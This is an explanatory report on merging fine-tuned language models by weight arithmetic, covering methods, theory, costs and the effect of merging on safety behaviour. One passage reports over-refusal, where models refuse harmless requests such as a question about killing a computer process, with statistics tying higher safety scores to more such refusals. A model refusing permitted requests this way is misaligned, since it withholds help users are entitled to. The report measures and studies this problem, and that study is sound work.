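# Merging fine-tuned language models without retraining: cost, multi-task performance and inherited safety problems

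## What model merging is and why developers use it

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their parameters. With large language models, the networks are usually adapted versions of the same original model, each good at something different, and the aim is a single model that can do what all of them do. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the practice to averaging snapshots of one network from different points in its training. Merging spread because models to merge became plentiful. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts over a million of them, many adapted from a shared original.

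### Weights, base models and experts

A language model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets these weights using a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them somewhat by continuing the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

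Suppose a firm takes one such model and fine-tunes three copies of it, the first on programming problems, the second on medical questions and the third on transcripts from its customer-service desk. The starting model is called the base model, and each fine-tuned copy is called an expert. The three experts have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and each weight started at the same value in all three. Subtracting the base model's weights from an expert's gives that expert's task vector, which is the change fine-tuning made to each weight. The most common form of merging multiplies each task vector by a merging coefficient, a number that sets how strongly that vector counts, and adds the three results to the base model's weights.

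Many experts on public sites are shared as small adapters rather than full copies of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model and trains only two small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts, whose product is added to the original weights. An adapter takes up a fraction of the full model's space, which makes storing several experts much cheaper.

### Five ways to cover three jobs

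The firm now wants one system that writes code, answers medical questions and handles customers. The easiest option is to run all three experts side by side. This needs no new data or training, and each answer comes as fast as it would from a single model, but the firm needs enough memory for three models and has three systems to maintain. It also needs a way to tell which expert should answer each query.

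A router can send each query to one expert or blend the experts in proportions that depend on the query. Memory still grows with the number of experts, routing adds a little time, and most routers need example queries from each task to learn from. Song and Zheng warn that a badly calibrated router may send every query to a single expert. Some routers need no training. For example, Arrow, which Lotfi and colleagues used as a baseline, derives its routing rule from the adapters' weights.

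An ensemble runs every query through all three experts and averages their probabilities for the next token, without having to choose between them. An equal-weight ensemble needs no new data or training, but it keeps all three models in memory and uses three times as much computation per token as a single model.

The main alternative to merging is retraining on mixed data, in which the firm pools the examples for all three jobs and fine-tunes one model on them. This gives the memory use and speed of one model, but it requires a new training run and access to all the data. That access is often missing because developers who publish a model frequently keep its training data private. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning*, also cite the computing cost and the difficulty of balancing the mixture, since giving one task more weight can worsen performance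 on another. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, a test suite for merging methods, point out that separate teams may want different kinds of training for their skills, such as reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning and training on human preferences for instruction following, and that these are hard to combine in one run.

A merged model uses as much memory and runs as fast as a single expert, and the simplest form of merging needs neither the original data nor a training run. However, merging can reduce quality, because the changes that made the medical expert good at medicine may disturb those that made the coding expert good at code. This loss is called interference.

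Lotfi and colleagues compared most of these options directly. They used Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with ten LoRA experts, each trained on a group of similar tasks. They measured average prediction error on 256 tasks without indicating which task each input came from. A router trained for the purpose did best, followed by ensembling. Merging did worse than ensembling even when the researchers optimised the merging coefficients. Equal-weight merging beat only one of their baselines, a single adapter trained on all 256 tasks.

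That last result is only weak evidence that merging beats retraining. Each of the ten experts had already trained on pooled data from its group of tasks, so much of the mixing happened before the merge. A single small adapter may also have had too little capacity for 256 tasks. He and colleagues tested larger models on five broad domains and found that retrained models were generally stronger on the tasks they had trained for, particularly where the tasks did not conflict and a balanced mixture was possible.

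The options can also be combined. Lotfi and colleagues trained a single model to imitate their best ensemble, which removed the extra computation per token but added a second stage of training. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes a hybrid in which developers train several branches, each on a data mixture weighted towards one objective, then merge them and repeat the process. On two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, the hybrid scored higher on average than every merging-only method in the comparison. The branches can train in parallel, so the process takes about as long as one mixed-data run, though it uses more computation in total. The hybrid requires training data, so a firm that downloaded its medical expert model and never had the data cannot use it.

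### What advocates promise

Song and Zheng present merging as a way to "compose specialized capabilities at minimal cost". A merged model needs no more computing resources to run than any one of its experts, and replacing several models with one cuts memory use in proportion to the number replaced, which matters most on phones and other small devices. Institutions that cannot share data, such as hospitals, can each train on their own records and exchange weights instead. Their survey also reports that merged models have ranked at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and that some outperform the experts they were made from. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, an earlier survey by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), makes much the same case, on the grounds that merging requires no data collection or expensive computation.

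Both surveys report limits to merging. Yang et al. call the results of plain averaging generally unsatisfactory and say the gap between merged models and their experts widens as the number of tasks grows. Song and Zheng describe research in which some combinations of experts failed badly after merging, whichever method the researchers tried. Commercial developers had adopted merging only sporadically by 2025. He et al. named two cases. Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 that it had trained with different settings. Cohere merged separately trained experts to make Command A, and only this case resembles the firm's.

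### What "training-free" covers

Merging is training-free when it produces the merged model without gradient updates, the small error-reducing corrections to the weights that make up ordinary training. The term describes only the merging step. The firm's three experts still had to be trained, which cost money. He et al. estimate that training several experts costs about as much as training one model on all the tasks, so merging is cheapest for developers who can use existing experts.

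Training-free merging may still need data. Developers usually choose the merging coefficients by trying several values and scoring each resulting model on validation data, which are examples set aside for this purpose. Of the eight methods that He and colleagues tested, only plain averaging needed nothing beyond the weights. Three others used 1,000 examples per task from the original training data, and the remaining four needed validation data to tune their settings. For some methods, this tuning took most of the running time.

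Song and Zheng nevertheless list several of the same methods as data-free. The formulas do run without data, but a coefficient that nobody has checked against examples may be poor. Fu and colleagues' method is training-free but relies heavily on measurement. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and then shrinks them, trying ten values for each of the two settings, which makes 100 combinations per expert. It then measures how adding or removing the changes in a single layer affects each task's score, and uses the results to find the layers where the experts conflict. The method never updates weights through gradients, but it has to run the model on task examples many times. Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, considered such searches to require so much computation that they built statistical models to predict a merged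 model's score from its settings, so that researchers can compare search algorithms without performing the merges.

A language model passes text through a sequence of layers, and "merging" can also mean building a new model by stacking layers from two models instead of combining their weights. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) reports that the community calls this "Frankenmerging" and that good recipes take far more trial and error to find than in weight merging. The two models need not share a base model, but the new model usually needs training because layers from one model were not trained on the output of layers from the other.

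The better-documented cases stack copies of one model, which ought to be easier, but developers still train the result afterwards. *XMainframe* (2024) built a model for old mainframe software from two copies of a 30-layer coding model, removing the last six layers from one and the first six from the other, then joining the rest into a 48-layer model. It then continued pretraining, because models built this way start out worse than the original. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) duplicated a run of middle layers chosen by measurement. Before further training, the larger model scored about the same as the smaller original, and two more stages of pretraining followed. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) lists this need to update the entire model as a drawback of stacking.

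### What a reliable merge has to do

The firm needs to know whether merging is reliable, not just whether it works on average. In the rest of this report, a merge is reliable if performance on each skill stays near that of its expert model, the result does not depend on a lucky choice of experts or settings, and the merge preserves safety behaviour.

Researchers usually measure the first of these by retention, the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of that task's expert. If the coding expert solves 60 problems out of 100 and the merged model solves 54, retention is 0.9. Averages over tasks can hide a serious loss. If the firm's merged model keeps all of its coding and customer-service skill but only 0.4 of its medical skill, mean retention is still 0.8. Song and Zheng describe a geometric mean that penalises one bad result more heavily, but here it gives 0.74, which still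 looks tolerable even though the model has lost most of its medical ability. The figure for each task therefore matters more than either average. High retention also proves little if the expert itself is weak at the task. Lotfi and colleagues found that 58 of 256 single-task experts were not the best in their collection at the task they had trained on.

How well a merge works depends partly on luck in the choice of models as well as the settings. Song and Zheng report evidence that two expert models may merge well under one method and badly under another, so compatibility depends on the method as well as the pair. If a developer tries fifty recipes and publishes the best, the score may be accurate for that model but a poor guide to what will happen when the developer later adds a legal expert.

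Without safety training, a model may answer a harmful request as readily as any other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form of this training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Other common methods reward the model for answers that human raters prefer, or have it revise its answers against a list of written principles. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

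A model can also over-refuse, meaning that it refuses harmless requests, most often ones that merely sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. According to Xue and colleagues, the harmful requests in the training examples also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat some of that wording as a cue to refuse. Models with higher safety scores also tend to over-refuse more often. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 leading models.

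A low harmful-response rate is weak evidence by itself, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring harmful responses and mistaken refusals together. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench check for mistaken refusals using harmless prompts that contain alarming words. He et al. measure both failures in merged models, using refusals on three collections of harmful prompts and accuracy on XSTest. But the standard tests count a refusal as mistaken only when the request is plainly harmless. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting round unjust or absurd rules, where a refusal may be wrong even though the request involves breaking a rule.

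All of this behaviour is stored in the same weights as the skill at coding or medicine, so merging them affects it too. The firm's base model may or may not have had safety training, and each round of fine-tuning may have changed the effects of any it had. Testing the three experts separately would not establish that the merged model is safe, because Song and Zheng caution that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its experts had.

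## How the merging methods work and why weights can be combined at all

Most merging methods differ in what they do to the task vectors before adding them to the base model. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, θᵢ the weights of expert i, and n the number of experts. The task vector of expert i is then τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀.

A toy model with four weights illustrates the arithmetic. Its base weights are (1, 1, 1, 1). Expert A has the task vector (0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0) and expert B has (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0), so A's weights are (1.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1) and B's are (0.8, 1.3, 1.1, 1). The two task vectors change the first two weights in opposite directions, both increase the third, and leave the fourth unchanged.

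### Plain averaging keeps 1/n of each task vector

The simplest merge takes the mean of the experts' weights:

merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applied this to models that had all learned the same task with different training settings. Developers normally keep the best model and discard the rest. A "uniform soup" averages all of them. A "greedy soup" starts with the most accurate model on validation data, then tries the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if adding it to the average does not lower accuracy. With 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the best single model classified 80.38% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. Merging models trained for the same task is easier than merging models trained for different tasks,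 such as coding and medicine.

Each expert is the base model plus its task vector, so the mean can be rewritten:

(1/n) × [(θ₀ + τ₁) + … + (θ₀ + τₙ)] = θ₀ + (1/n) × (τ₁ + … + τₙ)

Each fine-tuned model is the base model plus a task vector, so averaging n of them gives the base model plus 1/n of each task vector. In the toy model, averaging adds half of A and half of B to the base, or (0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0). Averaging ten experts keeps a tenth of each one's weight changes.

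Averaging n experts scales each one's weight changes by 1/n, but an expert's behaviour need not shrink in the same proportion. Suppose that the base model scores the right next token one point below a wrong one, that fine-tuning raises the right token by four points, and that scores move in proportion to the weights. In a three-way merge, a third of the change still puts the right token 0.33 points ahead, so a model that always picks the top token answers as the expert would. In a ten-way merge, a tenth of the change leaves it 0.6 points behind, and the answer is wrong. In a real network, scores also do not move in proportion to the weights, so 1/n predicts little about how much of an expert's behaviour the merged model keeps.

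### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term "task vector" and made the size of the addition adjustable:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here λ is the merging coefficient. Setting it to 1/n gives plain averaging. Setting it to 1 adds every task vector in full, which in the toy model means adding (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0). A developer can also give each expert its own coefficient λᵢ. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using validation data, and later researchers defaulted to 0.4 when they had none. That is slightly more than the 1/n used in averaging when there are three experts, and more than four times as much when there are eleven.

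Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left the toxic share at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. The experiment also illustrates that changes in behaviour can be far from proportional to changes in the weights. Fine-tuning raised the toxic share by 52 percentage points, but subtraction could lower it by at most 4.8 points because that was the original level.

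### TIES: trim, elect signs, average what agrees

According to *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), adding task vectors can lose information in two ways. A weight may be very important for one expert and hardly matter for the others, so averaging dilutes the important change. Fine-tuning may also have changed the same weight in opposite directions in two experts, so the changes partly cancel out. Their method addresses these problems in three steps.

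1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries from all experts. The sign of the sum becomes the elected sign.
3. Average what agrees. For each weight, take the mean of the non-zero entries that have the elected sign, and ignore all others.

The merged weights are θ₀ plus λ times the result. The table shows this method applied to the toy model, with only the two largest entries of each task vector kept.

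| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Task vector B | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Averaging adds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Task arithmetic adds (λ = 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A after trimming | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES adds (λ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

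For the first weight, the trimmed entries add up to 0.4, so the method chooses the positive sign and discards B's −0.2. The merged model gets A's full change, three times what averaging would have left. This is good for A, but B's skill may have depended on the −0.2. The method chooses the sign by total size, not by the number of experts on each side. If three experts had changes of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, it would choose the negative sign.

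Yadav and colleagues supported trimming by testing eleven single-task models, which performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their weight changes as with all of them. They also found sign conflicts even between two models trained on the same task. A sign conflict therefore does not prove that two skills are incompatible, since models can learn the same skill while changing some weights in opposite directions.

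The formula for TIES varies between papers. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) follows the original and divides by the number of experts that agree. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a formula whose last step divides by all n experts, which would halve the result in the toy model to (0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0). The study also sets λ to 0.1, whereas Yadav and colleagues recommend 1 for developers without validation data. A TIES merge with these settings can barely move away from the base model, so its scores are weak evidence of how the original recipe would perform.

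### DARE: drop at random and rescale

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, a method that goes further in discarding changes. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, regardless of the entry's size, and multiplies every surviving entry by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and the random draw keeps the first and third entries of A, the vector becomes (1.2, 0, 0.4, 0). Over many draws, the first entry is 1.2 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average is still 0.6. The developer applies DARE to each task vector, then merges the results with task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

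Yu and colleagues offer what they call a "rough proof" that this preserves an expert's behaviour. It concerns a single linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Let h₀ be the layer's output in the base model and Δh the amount that fine-tuning added to it. If the survivors are multiplied by γ, then

expected output after DARE = h₀ + (1 − p) × γ × Δh

and setting γ to 1/(1 − p) restores h₀ + Δh. The result is correct but covers only the average over many random draws, whereas a developer makes one draw and then passes the output through many nonlinear layers. The variance that a single draw gives an entry is p/(1 − p) times the entry squared. That is nine times the square when p is 0.9 and 99 times when p is 0.99.

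The proof also holds for task vectors of any size, so it cannot explain why DARE works on some and fails on others. Yu and colleagues found these limits by experiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, entries mostly stayed within 0.002 of zero, and DARE could remove 90% or even 99% of them with little loss. After further pretraining, the entries reached about 0.03 and the method stopped working. Larger models tolerated higher values of p.

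Yu and colleagues separately hypothesize that dropping entries reduces interference. With two experts and a drop rate p of 0.9, both entries for a given weight survive only 1% of the time, so the experts seldom change the same weight. But each surviving entry is scaled to ten times its original size. Averaged over all draws, DARE followed by task arithmetic makes the same change to the weights as task arithmetic alone. Any benefit must come from how a nonlinear network responds to a few large changes instead of many small ones.

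### SLERP and Model Stock

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Hitit and colleagues credit it to Shoemake, who published it in 1985 as a way to animate rotating objects. If Ω is the angle between two weight vectors and t runs from 0 to 1, then

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × θ₂

In the toy model, the angle between the two experts is about 22 degrees. Halfway along the arc, both fractions equal 0.509, and the merged weights are (1.222, 1.120, 1.171, 1.018). This is the plain average scaled up by 1.8%, which changes even the fourth weight, although fine-tuning left it the same in both experts. Real fine-tuning changes the weights much less than this, so the angle is very small and SLERP gives almost the same result as averaging.

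The outcome is different if a developer applies SLERP to the task vectors instead of the full weights. For two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, averaging gives a vector 0.71 times as long as either one, whereas SLERP keeps the full length. A recipe that names only SLERP leaves unclear whether it was applied to the task vectors or the full weights. SLERP also combines only two models at a time, so merging three requires two rounds, and the order can change the result.

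*Model Stock* uses angles for a different purpose. Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. Within each layer, all the task vectors had nearly the same length, and any two of them formed nearly the same angle. The models therefore lay on a thin shell around a common centre, and weights closer to that centre were more accurate. A single model was 13.1 units from the centre and scored 79.72% on ImageNet. The average of two was 9.2 units away and scored 80.24%, and the average of all 50 scored 80.59%.

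Training 50 models is expensive, so Model Stock estimates the centre from two models and the base model. It works layer by layer, using the angle φ between the two task vectors:

merged weights = t × (average of the experts) + (1 − t) × θ₀, where t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

The fraction t follows from the regularity that Jang and colleagues measured. If the base model is the origin and every task vector has length l, the inner product of any two task vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is l² cos φ. The centre is the mean of a very large number of task vectors, so its inner product with any one of them, or with the average of two, is also l² cos φ. The squared length of the average of two is l²(1 + cos φ)/2. Dividing l² cos φ by this squared length gives t, which locates the point nearest to the centre on the line from the base model to the average. For N models, the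 squared length of the average is l²(1 + (N − 1) cos φ)/N, so t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ).

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes the cosine in Model Stock as a measure of signal to noise. Whatever two training runs have in common counts as signal, and the method shrinks the rest towards the base model. This makes sense when the runs differ only by chance, but when one expert learned coding and the other medicine, the differences are the skills. If their task vectors are perpendicular, cos φ is 0, t is 0, and Model Stock returns the base model unchanged. The toy experts do even worse, because their cosine is −0.54, so t is about −2.4 and the merged model moves away from both of them. Hitit and colleagues included Model Stock as a stress test outside its intended use, and their merged models stayed very close to the base model, as expected from the formula.

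### Weighting by importance and splitting into directions

Fisher-weighted merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022, gives each expert more say over the weights that matter most to it. The measure of importance is Fisher information, which captures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. The full version would need a number for every pair of weights, so practical versions keep one number Fᵢ per weight and expert, and ignore how weights interact:

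merged weight = (F₁θ₁ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + … + Fₙ)

If the first toy weight has an importance of 3 for A and 1 for B, the merged value is (3 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.8)/4 = 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the plain average. Computing the importance requires example inputs and gradients but no gradient updates. Song and Zheng note that the formula gives the most probable merged weights under Gaussian assumptions about the parameters, but this justifies the formula only as far as those assumptions hold. RegMean, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead solves separately for each linear layer's weights, choosing those whose outputs are closest, in squared error, to the experts' outputs.

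Singular-vector methods work on whole weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. One layer of a task vector usually has a few strong pieces and many weak ones. In 2025, Gargiulo and colleagues used the strong pieces to identify the directions that matter for each task and to reduce the overlap between experts. The same year, Marczak and colleagues separated directions that several experts share from those specific to one task. Unlike TIES, which treats each weight independently, these methods can detect conflicts between patterns that extend over thousands of weights.

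### Low-loss paths between models with a common start

None of these formulas explains why the result should be a working model. A network's loss is a number that measures its errors on a set of examples, and for most ways of changing the weights of a trained network, the loss goes up. Consider the straight line from one trained model to another, with points (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The plain average is the point where α = ½. Two models are linearly mode connected if, all along this line,

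loss at any point ≤ the larger of the two models' losses + ε

for some small ε. The largest excess along the line is the loss barrier between the models.

Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that networks which share the first part of their training tend to have this property, and fine-tuned experts share all of their pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues examined a two-dimensional slice of the weight space containing the original CLIP model and two fine-tuned versions. They saw a single basin of low error, and none of the three models was at its lowest point. They write that fine-tuned models "often appear" to lie in one basin. This is an observed pattern with known exceptions, such as models fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights by a large amount.

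There is also a small piece of proof. Suppose that the slope of the loss never changes faster than some rate L, and let D be the distance between the two models. Along the line between them, the loss can then curve downwards by at most LD². Adding (LD²/2)α² cancels any such curvature and leaves a convex function, whose value at the midpoint cannot exceed the mean of its values at the ends. Rearranging gives the bound that Song and Zheng present:

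loss of the average − mean of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × D²

Experts fine-tuned from the same model are close together, so D is small and the guarantee is tighter. Song and Zheng also assume that training has brought both models to points where the loss is nearly flat, but the argument doesn't need this assumption. L is hard to estimate for a large language model, so the bound explains why distance matters but doesn't predict how well a given merge will perform.

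The definition and the bound each concern one loss at a time, so neither guarantees that the firm's merged model will keep both its coding and medical skills. On coding problems, the medical expert has the larger loss, so the two experts count as connected even if the merged model codes as badly as the medical expert. If the coding expert's loss on these problems is 0.5 and the medical expert's is 1.5, the bound guarantees, at best, that the merged model's loss is no higher than about 1.0. Linear mode connectivity explains why averaging does not wreck the network, but it does not explain how a merged model keeps both skills.

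### Near-perpendicular task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between CLIP task vectors for different image tasks and found most pairs close to perpendicular. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that involve recognising digits and two that use satellite pictures. They speculated that perpendicular vectors can be added with little interference. If B is perpendicular to A, adding B doesn't change how far the model has moved in direction A.

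It is unclear how much this explains. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 1/√d, or about 0.00003 for a billion weights. Any two unrelated vectors would therefore be expected to be nearly perpendicular, so finding that they are does not establish that the behaviours they encode are independent. Perpendicular vectors can also conflict over individual weights. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but push the second weight in opposite directions, which TIES would treat as a conflict.

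What the firm cares about is how adding the medical task vector changes the model's output on coding problems. If the weights change only a little, the output for an input x is approximately

output of the base model + g(x) · τ

where g(x) is the gradient, which records how much the output responds to each weight when the input is x, and the dot stands for an inner product. If this approximation were exact, the effects of different task vectors would simply add up. The interference that the medical vector causes on a coding problem would be g(x) · τ(medical), which is zero when the medical vector is perpendicular to the gradients on coding problems. The angle between the two task vectors does not appear in that expression. As a small illustration, suppose that the toy model's output is the sum of its first and third weights. Expert A then raises the output by 0.8, B lowers it by 0.1, and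 task arithmetic with λ = 1 raises it by 0.7.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied this idea in 2023 under the name "weight disentanglement", meaning that each task vector affects the model's output only on inputs from its own task. According to Yadav and colleagues' summary of that work, the property arises during pretraining, and fine-tuning the linear approximation instead of the full network strengthens it. Effects add up in a linear model as a matter of mathematics, but the evidence that pretrained networks behave in roughly this way is experimental, and the property can fail for any particular pair of experts.

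*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports a related pattern in the internal features of the models it tested. In the last five blocks, the features after adding two task vectors were close to the sum of the features that each vector produced alone. This describes merging in terms of features instead of weights, but according to the paper, it "remains unclear" why adding features should produce a multi-task model. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of task vectors in nonlinear transformers, the family of networks that includes current language models. Earlier claims that a suitable λ lets one merged model handle several tasks had rested mainly on experiments.

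The two accounts of interference lead to different remedies. Trimming and sign election should help if conflicts lie in individual weights, but conflicts in overlapping directions require a method that uses whole matrices or the gradients on real inputs. Song and Zheng list the point at which interference becomes impossible to resolve as an open question, and they report no formula that reliably predicts, before merging, whether two experts will work together.

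### Why different base models break the arithmetic

Two models with different layer sizes cannot be merged by adding their weights, because the entries do not correspond. A less obvious problem arises when models have the same shape but started from different random weights, because the hidden units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

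A small network with one input and two hidden units shows how this affects averaging. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its outgoing weight. The network adds the two results. In the first network, unit 1 has incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and unit 2 has (−1, −1), so the output always equals the input. The second network has the same units in swapped positions and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights gives (0, 0) for both units, so the merged network always outputs zero.

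A layer with only 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each additional layer multiplies that number. Two separate pretraining runs will almost never arrive at the same ordering. Fine-tuning from a common base model avoids the problem because the changes are small and leave each unit in its place and mostly in its role. The two tiny networks are equally good solutions, but their average is useless. This casts doubt on a stronger claim in Song and Zheng's survey, that in very large networks the set of best solutions is often convex, so that any mixture of solutions is also a solution. The claim can hold at most within a region where the units already line up.

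Researchers can try to reorder one model's units to match the other's before merging. Song and Zheng cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that supports this approach by showing that sufficiently wide two-layer networks, trained by standard stochastic gradient descent, are linearly mode connected with high probability. The proof does not cover language models, which have dozens of layers and a more complicated structure. Even after reordering, the averages and spreads of the internal signals may not match, and the merged model may need a further correction.

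Even models fine-tuned from the same base may merge poorly. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate during fine-tuning hurt merged models more than it hurt the individual experts. They suspect this explains some of their uneven results when adding task vectors from language models that others had trained. A firm that downloads its experts may not know what learning rate their developers used.

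It also has to identify the exact starting model. Suppose the coding expert started from a plain pretrained model and the customer-service expert from a chat version of it. Subtracting the plain model's weights from both would put all of the chat training, including any safety training, into the customer-service task vector. The merging coefficient would then scale the weight changes from chat training and customer-service training together.

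### The October 2026 account: merging as a restricted search

The explanations above all address why task vectors can be added. In October 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, asked what developers rule out when they only add task vectors. Someone who merges three experts by tuning three coefficients searches only three dimensions, although the model has billions of weights that could change. In the toy model, every merge by task arithmetic has the form θ₀ + aA + bB. These merges form a plane, and none of them changes the fourth weight.

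TIES produces a vector outside this plane, since no choice of a and b gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0). Once that vector is fixed, only λ is left to tune, so the search runs along a single line. Giving every layer its own coefficients enlarges the search space, but three experts with 32 layers each still need only 96 coefficients, a tiny number compared with the full model's parameters.

Yang and colleagues call this restriction implicit regularisation. Regularisation means limiting a model's freedom so that it does not fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. It is implicit here because the limit comes from the form of the formula, which nobody chose for that purpose. To test whether the restriction helps, they took the validation data that developers normally use to pick coefficients and used it to run ordinary gradient descent on the merged model's weights instead. They ran this test on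 nine image tasks with CLIP models and four language tasks with models of up to 4 billion parameters.

On the nine image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient reached an average accuracy of 62.4%. The best result found in the space of task vectors was 65.1%, while gradient descent on the weights reached 80.5% with the same data. The change made by gradient descent was then split into a part within the space of task vectors and a part perpendicular to it. The first part alone lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, and the two together raised it by 17.66. The change pointed mostly outside the space, but almost any direction would when there are millions of dimensions. The evidence that better weights were available there is therefore the difference in accuracy.

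A second experiment added one direction to the space, sampled models at random from the enlarged space and kept the best. Accuracy for task arithmetic with the smallest CLIP model rose from 65.1% to 68.8%. For language models, the evidence from task arithmetic is much weaker, with 70.5 against 70.2 on one model and 80.2 against 80.5 on another, both differences within the margin of error. The extra direction came from a gradient, so the method did not leave the original space by chance alone.

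The older explanation for a merged model's losses is that experts interfere with one another, which TIES and DARE address by cleaning up the task vectors before adding them. Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the loss to the restricted search, which cleaning does not fix when developers can adjust only the coefficients. But this account still depends on the shared start and limited interference to explain why the space of task vectors contains good models. Yang and colleagues' results support both views, since gradient descent did better when it started from a merged model than from the base model, and better merges generally led to better final models.

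Gradient descent on the weights also requires training. Its best results come from briefly retraining a merged model on mixed data, so they show what a developer loses by merging without training but don't provide a better formula for doing so.

How much the developer gives up by tuning only coefficients depends on the data available. With one labelled image for each of the 856 classes in the nine image tasks, gradient descent beat coefficient tuning by 67.2% to 62.4%, but that advantage disappeared with a simpler training algorithm, which reached 62.2%. With only two tasks and very few examples, coefficient tuning won. Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single coefficient cannot adapt much, so it leaves systematic errors, but it also cannot memorise a handful of examples. The restriction probably helps if the firm has only a few dozen test questions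 for each job, but with thousands it may be the main limit on the merged model's performance.

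## What merging saves compared with retraining

Brief retraining can improve a merged model considerably if the developer has suitable data, so the case for merging without training depends on how much computation and data it saves.

### The cost for a model with 8 billion weights

Suppose that the firm's base model has 8 billion weights and that the firm now wants it to do five jobs, for which it has 1 billion tokens of training examples in total. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to run the text through the model and four to compute the gradients. Retraining on the mixed data then takes

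6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Merging five experts by task arithmetic takes eleven operations per weight: five subtractions to get the task vectors, four additions to sum them, one multiplication by the merging coefficient and one addition to the base model. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 10¹¹ operations.

The firm also has to find a good coefficient. Running a model on text, without training it, takes two operations per weight per token. If the firm tries 20 settings and scores each on 1 million tokens, the tests take 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about 3 million times as many as the merge itself, but 1/150 as many as retraining.

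| Step | Operations | Compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Merging five experts once | 10¹¹ | 1/480,000,000 |
| Testing one setting on 1 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1/3,000 |
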